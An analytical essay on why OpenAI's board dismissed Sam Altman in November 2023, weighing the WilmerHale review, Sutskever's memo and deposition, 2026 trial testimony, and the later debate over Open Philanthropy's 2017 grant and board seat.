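- The directors believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and they did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
- They acted in a hurry. They did not warn important partners, hold a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns.
- They had the right to dismiss him, but "his conduct did not mandate removal".

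Altman's supporters could point to the last finding, and Fortune (2024) described the announcement as an attempt to "close the door" on the affair. But the finding is modest, because boards often dismiss chief executives they could have kept, and very little short of serious misconduct would *mandate* a dismissal. The summary contains no finding that Altman had been candid or that the directors were wrong to distrust him. The second finding, likewise, means only that the directors gave their reasons honestly, not that their judgement of Altman was correct.

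The first finding is a serious problem for the theory that fear of extinction drove the decision. The lawyers, who had access to documents and witnesses that no columnist had, specifically ruled out worries about the pace of development. The directors who lost their seats had no reason to protect OpenAI, and they have also described the cause as a loss of trust.

There are still reasons for caution. The committee belonged to a board formed as part of the deal to reinstate Altman, and a finding against him could have restarted the crisis. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to announce that product safety had nothing to do with the matter. It published only the summary, and The New Yorker later reported that the inquiry had produced no written report. Altman told the magazine that the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this.

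In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Mowshowitz called the investigation "mostly fake". He took the New Yorker's reporting to mean that the committee had looked narrowly for evidence of possible crimes so that it could clear Altman and get back to normal. His reading is harsher than the evidence requires, because the published summary includes findings about trust and management as well as possible wrongdoing. But his complaint about the missing report is fair, because without one outsiders cannot tell which accusations the lawyers examined or which they believed.

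### Toner's account in May 2024

Six months after the dismissal, Toner became the first of the directors to explain it publicly in detail, in a podcast interview. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had told the board about what they called "psychological abuse" by Altman and had supplied screenshots of him allegedly lying and manipulating people. Many employees, she added, had feared retaliation if they did not support his return.

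That month she and McCauley also wrote in The Economist that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They argued more broadly that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

Toner was not under oath and had a reputation to defend after months of ridicule. She spoke late enough to be able to shape her account in response to her critics. But much of it was specific enough for others to contradict. Several people knew whether the directors had heard about ChatGPT before its release, for instance, and McCauley made the same complaint in her testimony two years later. The two executives' screenshots were potentially stronger evidence, because someone had collected them before the dismissal.

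### Sutskever's memo

The most detailed account of that evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, in which Musk claimed that they had betrayed the organisation's charitable purpose. On 1 October 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition. A user of the forum LessWrong later posted much of the transcript there as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

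Sutskever said he had discussed Altman with the three independent directors, who then asked him for supporting material. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request. In response he wrote a 52-page memo, which opened with the accusation that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He answered "Termination" when asked what he had thought the board should do.

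Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he expected Altman to "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

If his recollection is right, the director with the weakest connection to effective altruism asked for the evidence, and a co-founder of the company assembled it. Toner and McCauley still had to agree, but this doesn't look much like a plot by two outsiders. Sutskever had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The idea therefore predated Toner's paper, but his admission also shows that the removal was not a sudden response to a discovery.

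Sutskever's financial interests make his testimony more believable. He still had a stake in OpenAI, which had gained value since he left in 2024, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had also founded a competing AI company, but a witness who wanted to protect his stake would have had good reason to soften the accusation that Altman had lied. Sutskever confirmed that the accusation had been his view at the time.

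The memo was weak because Sutskever had checked so little of it. Most or all of the screenshots and many of the stories came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that Brockman had essentially been fired from Stripe, and never asked Brockman.

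OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about several people whose experiences appeared in the memo. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, a senior colleague whose legal advice Altman had allegedly misrepresented, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings between Murati and Altman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to two other employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he had not learned any facts that changed his mind.

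This is good evidence for WilmerHale's criticism of the process. It does not show that the accusations were false, and Murati herself repeated some of them under oath in 2026. But a board preparing to dismiss the head of such an important company should have interviewed the people in the memo, and probably should have heard from Altman.

Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and said this was because "the board was inexperienced" in board matters. That supports part of the critics' account of how the board handled Altman's removal, but he did not mention a closed circle of effective altruists.

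### The Anthropic connection

Eddy also asked about a possible conflict of interest. She questioned Sutskever about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, then about Holden Karnofsky, his marriage to Daniela Amodei, and the Amodeis' connection to Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to the foundation. Eddy's questions suggested that Toner wanted to help a competitor led by people she knew, rather than acting out of fear of extinction.

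The testimony closest to supporting this was about the day after the dismissal. Sutskever recalled Toner telling the directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner.

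Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* called this a "failed plot" to merge the two companies. But Sutskever's account conflicts with 2023 press reports that Dario Amodei had refused to discuss a deal. Even if Sutskever remembers correctly, the talks began after the board had dismissed Altman. A board that urgently needed new leadership might well call a rival whose founders had helped build OpenAI. The episode made the directors look partial to Anthropic, but it does not show that they dismissed Altman to arrange a merger.

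### The New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Sutskever and others had, at the board's request, compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other documents. The memo in the deposition was 52 pages, perhaps because the higher figure includes the material on Brockman. According to Tech Brew, the reporters also used more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI.

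The reporters wrote that the memos contained "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Many of the incidents were minor, and Mowshowitz thought that none would be damning in isolation and that the case rested on the pattern. He considered the *New Yorker* article mostly fair and consistent with what he had already reported about the board, though he thought it framed events as suspicious too often.

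This kind of case is hard to judge from outside. Many small deceptions can be better evidence of character than one large one, because they are harder to explain as mistakes. But a critic looking for a pattern can also find one by collecting every misunderstanding over several years. Sutskever said, as one example, that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever regarded this as lying, though another manager might call it avoiding an argument.

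Amodei's notes need the same care. He made them before the board crisis, which is a point in their favour, but he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. They also describe an earlier period, so they cannot directly show what the directors were thinking in November 2023.

### Testimony at the trial

Musk's case reached a federal jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His lawyers had a strong incentive to make Altman look dishonest. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

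The trial was valuable for the history of the board because so many of the people involved testified under oath. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported Toner's recorded testimony that Sutskever had started the process by confiding his concerns. She said there had been "no one single cause". The directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", which covered Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight.

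McCauley gave a similar account in a recorded deposition. According to The Mendocino Voice, she described "buckets of concerns" that included lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. The board was also hearing that others in the company had begun to copy the dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

Sutskever repeated at the trial that he had spent about a year considering Altman's removal. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. His reason for reversing the decision was not an admission that his complaints had been wrong.

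Murati's testimony mattered most, because she had been the source for so much of the memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and said he had at times deceived her and others. She had no seat on the board and had worked for Altman's return in November 2023, so she was hard to dismiss as an ally of the directors who wanted him gone. But by 2026 she ran her own AI company, which gave her some interest in OpenAI's troubles.

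Altman rejected all of this when he took the stand on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered that he did not know what they had said but did not agree. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he refused to concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court.

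His explanation is close to WilmerHale's and partly compatible with the directors' accounts. Both sides agree that trust had broken down but disagree about whether Altman's dishonesty caused it.

**Neither Altman's supporters nor his critics can cite the verdict as a finding on his honesty.** *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May after two hours of deliberation. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. Its verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Even a ruling on the merits would have been mainly about what OpenAI's founders did with Musk's donations.

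### The board's silence and the campaign to reinstate Altman

Almost none of this evidence was public in November 2023. The directors had a 52-page memo, but their public explanation was that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with them.

Part of the explanation is that Sutskever, according to his deposition, had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way", so he saw no need to win them over. The directors were also worried about leaks. Almost any convincing example would have pointed to Murati as its source, and they had just made her interim chief executive. By Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back, so she might not have stood behind her screenshots if the directors had published them then.

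Altman's side did not have this difficulty. The New Yorker reported that he went back to his house in San Francisco and planned his return to OpenAI with lawyers, former employees, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Lehane encouraged him to be active on social media. Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman has said that he was at first inclined to accept the dismissal, and he testified that he was angry, hurt and reluctant to return. Mowshowitz thought the New Yorker's reporting differed from Altman's account.

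McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is second-hand, but it fits the way the story developed. Employees heard from Altman and Brockman, whom they knew, while the directors gave them no detailed competing account.

Some of what the directors did say made matters worse. Executives had warned Toner that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that she told them its destruction could be consistent with its mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his own answer was "definitely 'No'". Toner's remark sounded like indifference to the company's survival because the board gave no examples of Altman's conduct to explain why it was prepared to take such a risk.

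Reporters therefore had a vague accusation from the board and a great deal of information from people who wanted Altman back. The theory that effective altruism motivated the board suited investors and Altman's allies because it shifted attention from his conduct to the directors' beliefs. But there is no evidence that Altman's camp invented the theory, and critics such as Solana and Khosla had strong opinions of their own.

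A book later gave the fullest explanation of the dismissal to that point, and *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, in Platformer, discussed whether it would have mattered if people had known this at the time. The explanation might not have saved the board, because the employees had a share sale at stake, many were loyal to Altman, and small management deceptions would have seemed a poor reason to risk the company. But if readers had known that the company's chief scientist had written the case against Altman and its chief technology officer had supplied most of the evidence, it would have been much harder to claim that Toner and McCauley had dismissed him over a fear of extinction.

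### Whether candour and safety were separate reasons

Both sides in 2023 tended to assume that the board had acted *either* because Altman was dishonest *or* because it was worried about AI. The specific accusations do not divide so neatly:

| Alleged conduct | Who described it | Connection with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly told Murati that the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board | Murati, under oath; Sutskever's memo, apparently about the same incident | Direct |
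| Gave the board inaccurate information about formal safety processes | Toner, in an interview | Direct |
| Failed to tell the board about a test of an early GPT-4 in India without safety approval | Mowshowitz, on the New Yorker's reporting | Direct |
| Did not tell the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT | Toner, in an interview; McCauley, under oath | Partial |
| Lied to a director about McCauley's intentions towards Toner | McCauley, under oath | Indirect, since the quarrel began with a paper critical of OpenAI |
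| Did not tell the board that he owned the start-up fund | Toner, in an interview | None |
| Told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about the running of the company | Sutskever, under oath | None |

The two explanations overlap most clearly in the first accusation. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had said a new model could skip this review. A section of the memo covered what seems to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo and Kwon's legal opinion.

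Such a falsehood would be a breach of candour even if the model was harmless, but it would also have removed a check meant to find out whether the model was harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this point at the trial as Musk's expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model later proved safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission.

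Schizer gave an opinion on assumed facts, and Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000. Those facts remain uncertain. Sutskever admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's sworn account is much better evidence of what Altman told her, but it does not establish that he was lying rather than mistaken.

This overlap also helps to reconcile the directors' accounts with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause. The directors had enough reason to act if they concluded that they could not rely on Altman's answers about safety, whether or not they thought that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous or that OpenAI was moving too fast. The nonprofit board's duty was to the mission, and it had few other ways of finding out what was happening inside the company. As McCauley testified, the structure depended on the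 leadership keeping the board informed, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

A belief that AI could be catastrophic may well have made the directors less willing to overlook what they saw as lies, and to that extent the critics were right that the directors' views about AI mattered. But OpenAI had said publicly from the beginning, through its founders and its charter, that the technology could be dangerous. Directors who took this seriously were doing what the organisation had asked of them. They would have had reason to worry about a chief executive they could not trust even if they had never heard of effective altruism.

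## How attention turned back to the 2017 grant

The 2017 grant helps explain why Toner had a vote, but it does little to explain the directors' reasons if they acted mainly because they no longer trusted Altman. Toner had followed Holden Karnofsky onto the board, which he had joined when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. Within a day of Altman's dismissal, people looking into Toner's background had found that connection, and the grant was back in the news more than six years after it was made.

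### Doubts about the grant before November 2023

A few effective altruists had been asking about the grant for at least two years. In the autumn of 2021, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, tried to work out whether Karnofsky was still a director. OpenAI had announced Toner's appointment in September, but its website still listed Karnofsky and not Toner. When the website later listed Toner but not Karnofsky, one reader called this "pretty wild", since his board seat had been a major condition of the grant. Someone noted that the money had covered only three years, so perhaps the seat had too. Another reader guessed that Karnofsky had agreed to Toner as his replacement, and wrote that Open Philanthropy had "bought a board seat" and it was not strange for the foundation to fill it.

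By 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and forum users were arguing about whether Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had sped up a dangerous race. One commenter thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, because it had cheaply bought influence over OpenAI and led the company to emphasize alignment more. The main danger the commenter saw was that the grant looked like an endorsement and might have drawn effective altruists into jobs there. A critic replied that this left out perhaps the most important harm, the grant's contribution to the race, and that even a 0.001 per cent contribution could still have meant the grant did more harm than good.

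Another participant asked the critic to suppose that the grant had made the race 0.001 per cent faster but OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, and called that "an amazingly good trade". The critic's instinct was that a 0.1 per cent speed-up would outweigh the same gain in safety, but a decent counterargument might have changed the critic's mind. Nobody had measured any of these quantities. When OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment project in July, one commenter took it as a sign that the grant had paid off. Another expected a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power to be a tiny fraction of what it would have by 2027.

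Karnofsky had also discussed the grant in a podcast interview in early 2023. He said it had given Open Philanthropy a board seat "for a few years" so that the foundation could help with OpenAI's governance early on. He thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, and he ranked the grant among neither the foundation's better ones nor its worse ones.

The forum discussion was still going when the board dismissed Altman. At 5:36 p.m. California time on 18 November, one participant wrote that the grant "still seems like a good bet", but worried that Altman and Brockman might return and remove the safety-focused directors. Four days later Altman was back, and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board. Another participant described a "sense of doom" about how "this decision" would play out. A reader asked whether that meant the original grant or the use of the board seat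 to remove Altman. The crisis had made it easy to judge the two decisions together, although they were six years apart and the seat had changed hands in between.

### Loeber's timeline

On the same Saturday, John Loeber published his timeline of the board. He wrote that people in technology were asking "who on earth are Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner?" The board had changed many times, but hardly anyone had paid attention because OpenAI always had bigger news.

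The records of who sat on OpenAI's board were inconsistent and incomplete. On 11 March 2019, for example, OpenAI published a blog post that listed Shivon Zilis as a director and a new homepage that listed Sue Yoon instead. The tax filing for that year matched the homepage. Loeber took Yoon's dates from her LinkedIn profile, and he found no source for when or how McCauley had joined. Karnofsky's arrival was much better documented, with a month, a sum of money and a public explanation.

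Loeber did not blame the grant for the crisis. He put more weight on the departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, and thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of them had stayed or been suitably replaced. He also thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he started working on Poe. A reader, citing Semafor, added that Altman had forced Hoffman out. The same reader pointed to press reports that a stalemate among the directors had kept the empty seats from being filled.

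Loeber objected to Toner and McCauley both advising the Centre for the Governance of AI, which he called "highly ideological". He would have asked McCauley to leave OpenAI's board, and ideally Toner too, but he doubted that asking Toner would have worked because her seat seemed to be "bought-and-paid-for". Here he assumed that Open Philanthropy still had a claim on the seat in 2023.

### How Toner came to succeed Karnofsky

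Some of the succession is well documented. OpenAI announced Toner's appointment on 8 September 2021. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky had been her manager, according to *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* (Bobrowsky, 2023), a Wall Street Journal interview with Toner that also ran in Kanebridge News. Karnofsky's name disappeared from OpenAI's website in October or November, and Loeber found no press release about his departure. OpenAI's tax filing for 2021 lists both, but only because both served at some point that year.

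Toner and Karnofsky knew each other from Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky's board seat looked permanent, so it seemed to Loeber that Karnofsky had picked Toner to take it. Forum readers had made the same guess in 2021. A later account, which a forum user quoted, was also cautious and called the idea speculation.

Loeber's guess about the succession was probably right, since journalists reported it as fact. In *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) reported in The Washington Post that Toner held Karnofsky's former seat. Their article has the same date as Loeber's timeline, so they may well have made the connection on their own. On 21 November an Australian newspaper reported that Karnofsky had invited Toner to replace him.

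But the departing director's invitation did not by itself appoint Toner, and OpenAI's leaders seem to have welcomed her. In 2021 Altman praised her understanding of AI around the world and her "emphasis on safety", which he called critical to OpenAI's mission. Brockman said he valued her thinking about AI's long-term risks.

Open Philanthropy also probably had no seat to pass on. The reader who corrected Loeber's account of Hoffman wrote that the deal had lasted only three years. If so, Karnofsky could nominate Toner but could not force OpenAI to accept her, and Toner could not choose her own successor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said the foundation had confirmed to them that the arrangement had lapsed. In March 2024, after OpenAI announced three new directors, another forum user asked what would happen to the Open Philanthropy seat. Someone replied that, as far as they knew,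 no such formal seat had existed since Karnofsky left.

These statements are second-hand, but they fit Karnofsky's own description of a seat "for a few years". If the arrangement began in March 2017 and lasted three years, it ended in spring 2020, more than a year before he left, and he must have stayed on because the other directors were content to have him. In that case, the $30 million put Karnofsky on the board but gave the foundation no right to choose his successor. Toner got her seat because Karnofsky recommended her and OpenAI was willing to accept her.

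### What nine articles mentioned

Nine articles from the three weeks after the dismissal give a rough idea of how far the story of the grant spread. They are not a representative sample, since all are in English and most were chosen because they discuss the directors or effective altruism. They are therefore probably more likely to mention the grant than the coverage as a whole. No published study seems to have counted such mentions more systematically. Henry Farrell wrote the post listed under the Lifeboat Foundation's name and published it on the group blog Crooked Timber.

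| Date in 2023 | Author or outlet | The 2017 grant | Karnofsky | Directors' ties to effective altruism or its funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Loeber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 18 November | De Vynck and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 November | Roberts | No | No | Yes |
| 20 November | Platformer | No | No | Yes |
| About 20 November | The Nation | No | No | No |
| 20 or 21 November | The Daily Beast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
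| 21 November | Lifeboat Foundation | No | No | Yes |
| 22 November | Obsolete | No | No | Yes |
| 8 December | Bobrowsky | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the nine mention the grant. Five describe the directors' ties but not the grant, and the ninth, Bobrowsky's interview, mentions Karnofsky only as Toner's predecessor and former manager. Even in this small group, most writers interested in the directors' beliefs did not mention the 2017 grant.

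The two press articles that mentioned the grant used it to explain Toner's background, and both simplified it. De Vynck and colleagues wrote that Open Philanthropy had "invested" $30 million, which sounds like a purchase of shares, but the money was a donation to a nonprofit. The Daily Beast wrote in a parenthetical sentence that Karnofsky gave the money, as if it were his own. Neither article discussed whether the grant had made OpenAI safer or helped it move faster. The forum users had argued about that for months, with a much smaller audience.

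The Daily Beast also tied Toner to Open Philanthropy's wider spending. It wrote that the foundation had given $300 million to groups working on existential risk from AI, and that Toner had "likely directed a large part" of that money. Its evidence was a profile that said she had helped increase grants from $10 million a year to more than $200 million. Two grants that Toner is known to have recommended in 2017 were far smaller: $1.5 million for work on AI policy at a law school in Los Angeles, and $260,000 for a former navy secretary's manuscript on the risks of new technologies. She may have recommended larger ones, but helping a foundation increase its grants does not show that she controlled where the money went.

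### Why the grant was easy to find

A reporter who looked up Toner in November 2023 would soon have come across Karnofsky, and then Open Philanthropy's page about the grant. The page had nearly everything a story needed, including the sum, the name of the official who would join the board, and the foundation's reasons. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother.

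In 2017 those relationships were a possible conflict of interest in a grant to a small research laboratory. By 2023 the Amodeis were running one of OpenAI's main competitors, so the disclosed relationships now linked OpenAI's former funder to a rival by marriage. Loeber mentioned the marriage, as did De Vynck and colleagues. Open Philanthropy had disclosed more than many private donors do, which made the grant decision easier to attack.

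Other kinds of influence left no such record. A later Wall Street Journal feature, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, describes a conversation at the group house in early 2016, a year before the grant. Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all Americans what was coming. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei thought it might be unwise to publicize their most optimistic predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. According to the feature, Karnofsky also got Brockman interested in some of the ideas behind effective altruism. These conversations may have affected OpenAI as much as anything Karnofsky did on its board, but nobody could have looked them up in November 2023.

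### Decisions that drew less attention

The grant was only one way the safety community had supported OpenAI. Many of OpenAI's safety staff were early adherents of effective altruism. A forum post written well after the crisis, *Why doesn’t EA denounce OpenAI?*, listed the movement's links to the company: the directors, the grant, the many effective altruists who had worked there, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had recommended OpenAI as a high-impact place to work "until recently".

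None of the nine articles discussed that career advice. Farrell came closest, remarking that people concerned about AI risk look for work in a field where funding and incentives "mostly point in a single direction".

The forum commenter who had praised the grant so highly in 2023 also argued that $30 million was unimportant compared with the work of effective altruists at OpenAI. The commenter guessed that people with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and admitted that most others would give a lower estimate. The commenter added that the grant was not responsible for most of these people being there. The estimate is a guess with no calculation behind it, but if it is even roughly right, career choices and the advice behind them deserved at least as much scrutiny as the grant.

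Career advice is much harder to write about than the grant because it has no single date, sum or signature. Each person who took a job made their own decision, often for several reasons, and advisers may never learn who followed their advice. Published career advice also didn't determine anyone's vote in November 2023.

Grants that Open Philanthropy never made are even harder to examine, because they have no public record. The foundation could have spent the $30 million on OpenAI's critics, for example, or on people pressing for regulation. After the crisis, one forum user suggested that effective altruists might have done better not to back Altman at all, so that they could criticise and constrain his company from outside. This is a serious alternative, but nobody can know what it would have achieved.

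OpenAI's part in the deal also got little attention. It had approached Open Philanthropy first and agreed to give a funder a seat on its board. Another forum commenter argued that Altman could have covered the $30 million himself, and that effective altruists had power at OpenAI only because he had given it to them. This probably overstates Altman's role, since OpenAI had several founders, but it is a useful correction to the idea that the movement simply bought its influence.

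The grant was more closely connected to the crisis than any career guide, which may be why reporters picked it out. It had brought Karnofsky onto the board, and he had brought in Toner. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, the minimum needed, so he would have kept his job if someone loyal to him had held Toner's seat.

But the board also needed both McCauley's and D'Angelo's votes to remove Altman, and few people asked how they had become directors. Loeber looked into McCauley's appointment and found nothing. Toner's appointment drew more attention because public documents connected it to a large sum of money.

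The documents cannot fully explain the attention either, because Open Philanthropy's page on the grant had been online for more than six years and few people outside the movement had shown much interest in it. The dismissal gave them a reason to look, and the page made the grant easier to find than the other decisions. The grant's part in the dismissal is also weak evidence of its effect on AI, because Toner's vote could be decisive on 17 November 2023 even if the $30 million had hardly changed how OpenAI built its models.

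## The dispute over whether the grant was a mistake

Toner's vote drew attention to the grant, but people in the safety community mostly argued about the broader question of whether a foundation worried about AI should have given $30 million to an organisation that was trying to build it. They argued mainly in comment threads. Some called the grant a clear error and wanted the people behind it to lose their influence. Others thought it had been a reasonable bet. A few thought it had been a good bet that the safety community wasted by losing the board seat.

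### Stephen Fowler's argument

In 2024 Stephen Fowler posted a short argument against the grant on LessWrong, which he originally called a "Very Spicy Take". He said he had no knowledge of Open Philanthropy's internal workings. The argument had three premises:

1. It was becoming clear that OpenAI was putting faster progress ahead of safety.
2. This was the default outcome, because companies and individuals rarely turn down great wealth and power.
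3. Decision-makers who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have no "skin in the game", meaning nothing of their own to lose.

Fowler concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be "allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future". He named Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, and quoted the foundation's disclosure that they shared a house. He suggested that objective outsiders might need to re-examine every major decision these people had taken part in.

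The second premise matters most, because without it the argument only shows that things turned out badly. One reader objected that OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so a rule about profit-seeking companies did not apply. Another answered that nonprofits can also pursue wealth and power, and that OpenAI's nonprofit status had given way as soon as it became inconvenient. Fowler then narrowed the claim, saying that funders should be exceptionally cautious about people whose stated goal is to build AGI, because their early promises are difficult to enforce and the rewards for breaking them could be enormous.

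This version of the argument is much stronger and fits the events of November 2023. The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft, the investors and the staff all had a lot to lose, and they got the decision reversed within five days. Still, a foundation that expects an AI company to neglect safety by default has a reason to try to change that, and a board seat is one way to try. The premise therefore counts against the grant only if the seat was unlikely to make much difference or the money did harm.

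Readers also questioned the third premise. One pointed out that many of these decision-makers already believed that advanced AI might kill them and everyone they knew, so they had as much to lose as anyone could. The same reader doubted that a funder in 2017 would have acted differently if warned that a large and varied field might unite to exclude them seven years later. Another replied that people worry about their professional reputations all the time.

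### The harms on Fowler's list

When other participants asked why the grant itself had been bad, Fowler gave more specific reasons:

- It seemed to have had little effect on governance, since the board had been unable to remove Altman.
- It helped OpenAI to "safety-wash" its product, or make it look safer than it was. Fowler admitted that he didn't know how much this had mattered.
- The relationship with Open Philanthropy had led people to work at OpenAI. He based this on what he had seen at conferences and on job boards.
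- It gave money directly to an organisation that was trying to build AGI, and any increase in speed could have done great harm.

Fowler's fifth complaint was that the foundation had taken seriously the idea of making AGI open source. Another participant quoted the grant page, which said that distributing AI broadly might turn out to be a promising way to reduce risks, or the opposite. After rereading the passage, Fowler accepted that the foundation might have been politely playing the idea down.

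Fowler also asked what else $30 million could have bought. He estimated that it could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, for about ten years at its 2017 budget or four at its 2020 budget. He thought it could also have paid for a Super Bowl advertisement about AI safety every year for three to five years, or saved the lives of about 1,300 children. The last figure looks too low, because by a common estimate GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $30 million might have saved about 6,000.

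These comparisons matter even if the grant did no harm, because money spent on OpenAI was not available for anything else. But they are weak evidence that the grant was a bad choice unless its benefits were small, and Fowler had not tried to measure the benefits. His claim about recruitment has the most support from the grant's defenders. Ryan Greenblatt, one of them, also thought that the grant's main possible harm was that it endorsed OpenAI and so drew effective altruists into jobs there.

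### The wider charge against the inside game

Another participant in the discussion of Fowler's post focused less on the grant than on the strategy behind it, which people on these forums call the "inside game". It means trying to make AI companies safer from within, through funding, board seats or jobs. The participant offered to defend the view that this strategy was "really bad, failed in predictable ways", and had badly damaged trust in the community's leaders. They thought many of the people involved should be let go.

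They gave two reasons for having expected failure. A company that could make billions would eventually resist its safety-minded insiders, and those insiders would acquire money, jobs and friendships that made it harder to criticise the company. They said they had publicly advised against the strategy since 2018. That is useful evidence that somebody predicted the problem, but the warnings began the year after the grant, so they bear more on the decision to continue the strategy than on the original decision.

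Trust suffers partly because people who want to keep their influence over a company have a reason not to criticise it in public, and outsiders can't tell whether they approve of the company or are being tactful. One participant, who was new to the field in 2017, remembered not trying very hard to form independent opinions because they assumed senior people had "secret subtle reasons" for doing counterintuitive things.

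Critics also cited a 2022 exchange in which someone asked Karnofsky about OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements, which forbid former employees to criticise the company. He replied, "I don't know whether OpenAI uses nondisparagement agreements; I haven't signed one." One critic said he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI, or asked Toner, the director with ties to effective altruism, to look into it. Karnofsky had left the board by then and could not have ordered an inquiry himself, but asking Toner would have been easy. The critic argued that the community had bought "a ticket to play the inside game" and then played it terribly, and that having an effective altruist on the board misled people about how public-spirited OpenAI would be.

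### The defence of the grant as a bet

Buck Shlegeris wrote the most direct reply to Fowler. He and Greenblatt both worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Open Philanthropy had funded, so neither was a disinterested judge of the foundation. Shlegeris quoted the grant page, which said the case for the grant depended on the partnership with OpenAI and the chance to influence its approach to safety and governance. He argued that even if OpenAI was bad, that alone would not show the grant was bad.

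If OpenAI is dangerous, that does not show that the grant was a mistake, just as a building's danger does not show that a fire inspector was wrong to visit it. Greenblatt worried that people who read only Fowler's original post would reason that because OpenAI was bad and Open Philanthropy had given it money, the people responsible must be bad too. Fowler agreed that the purpose of the grant had not been to speed up OpenAI, and apologised for the ambiguity.

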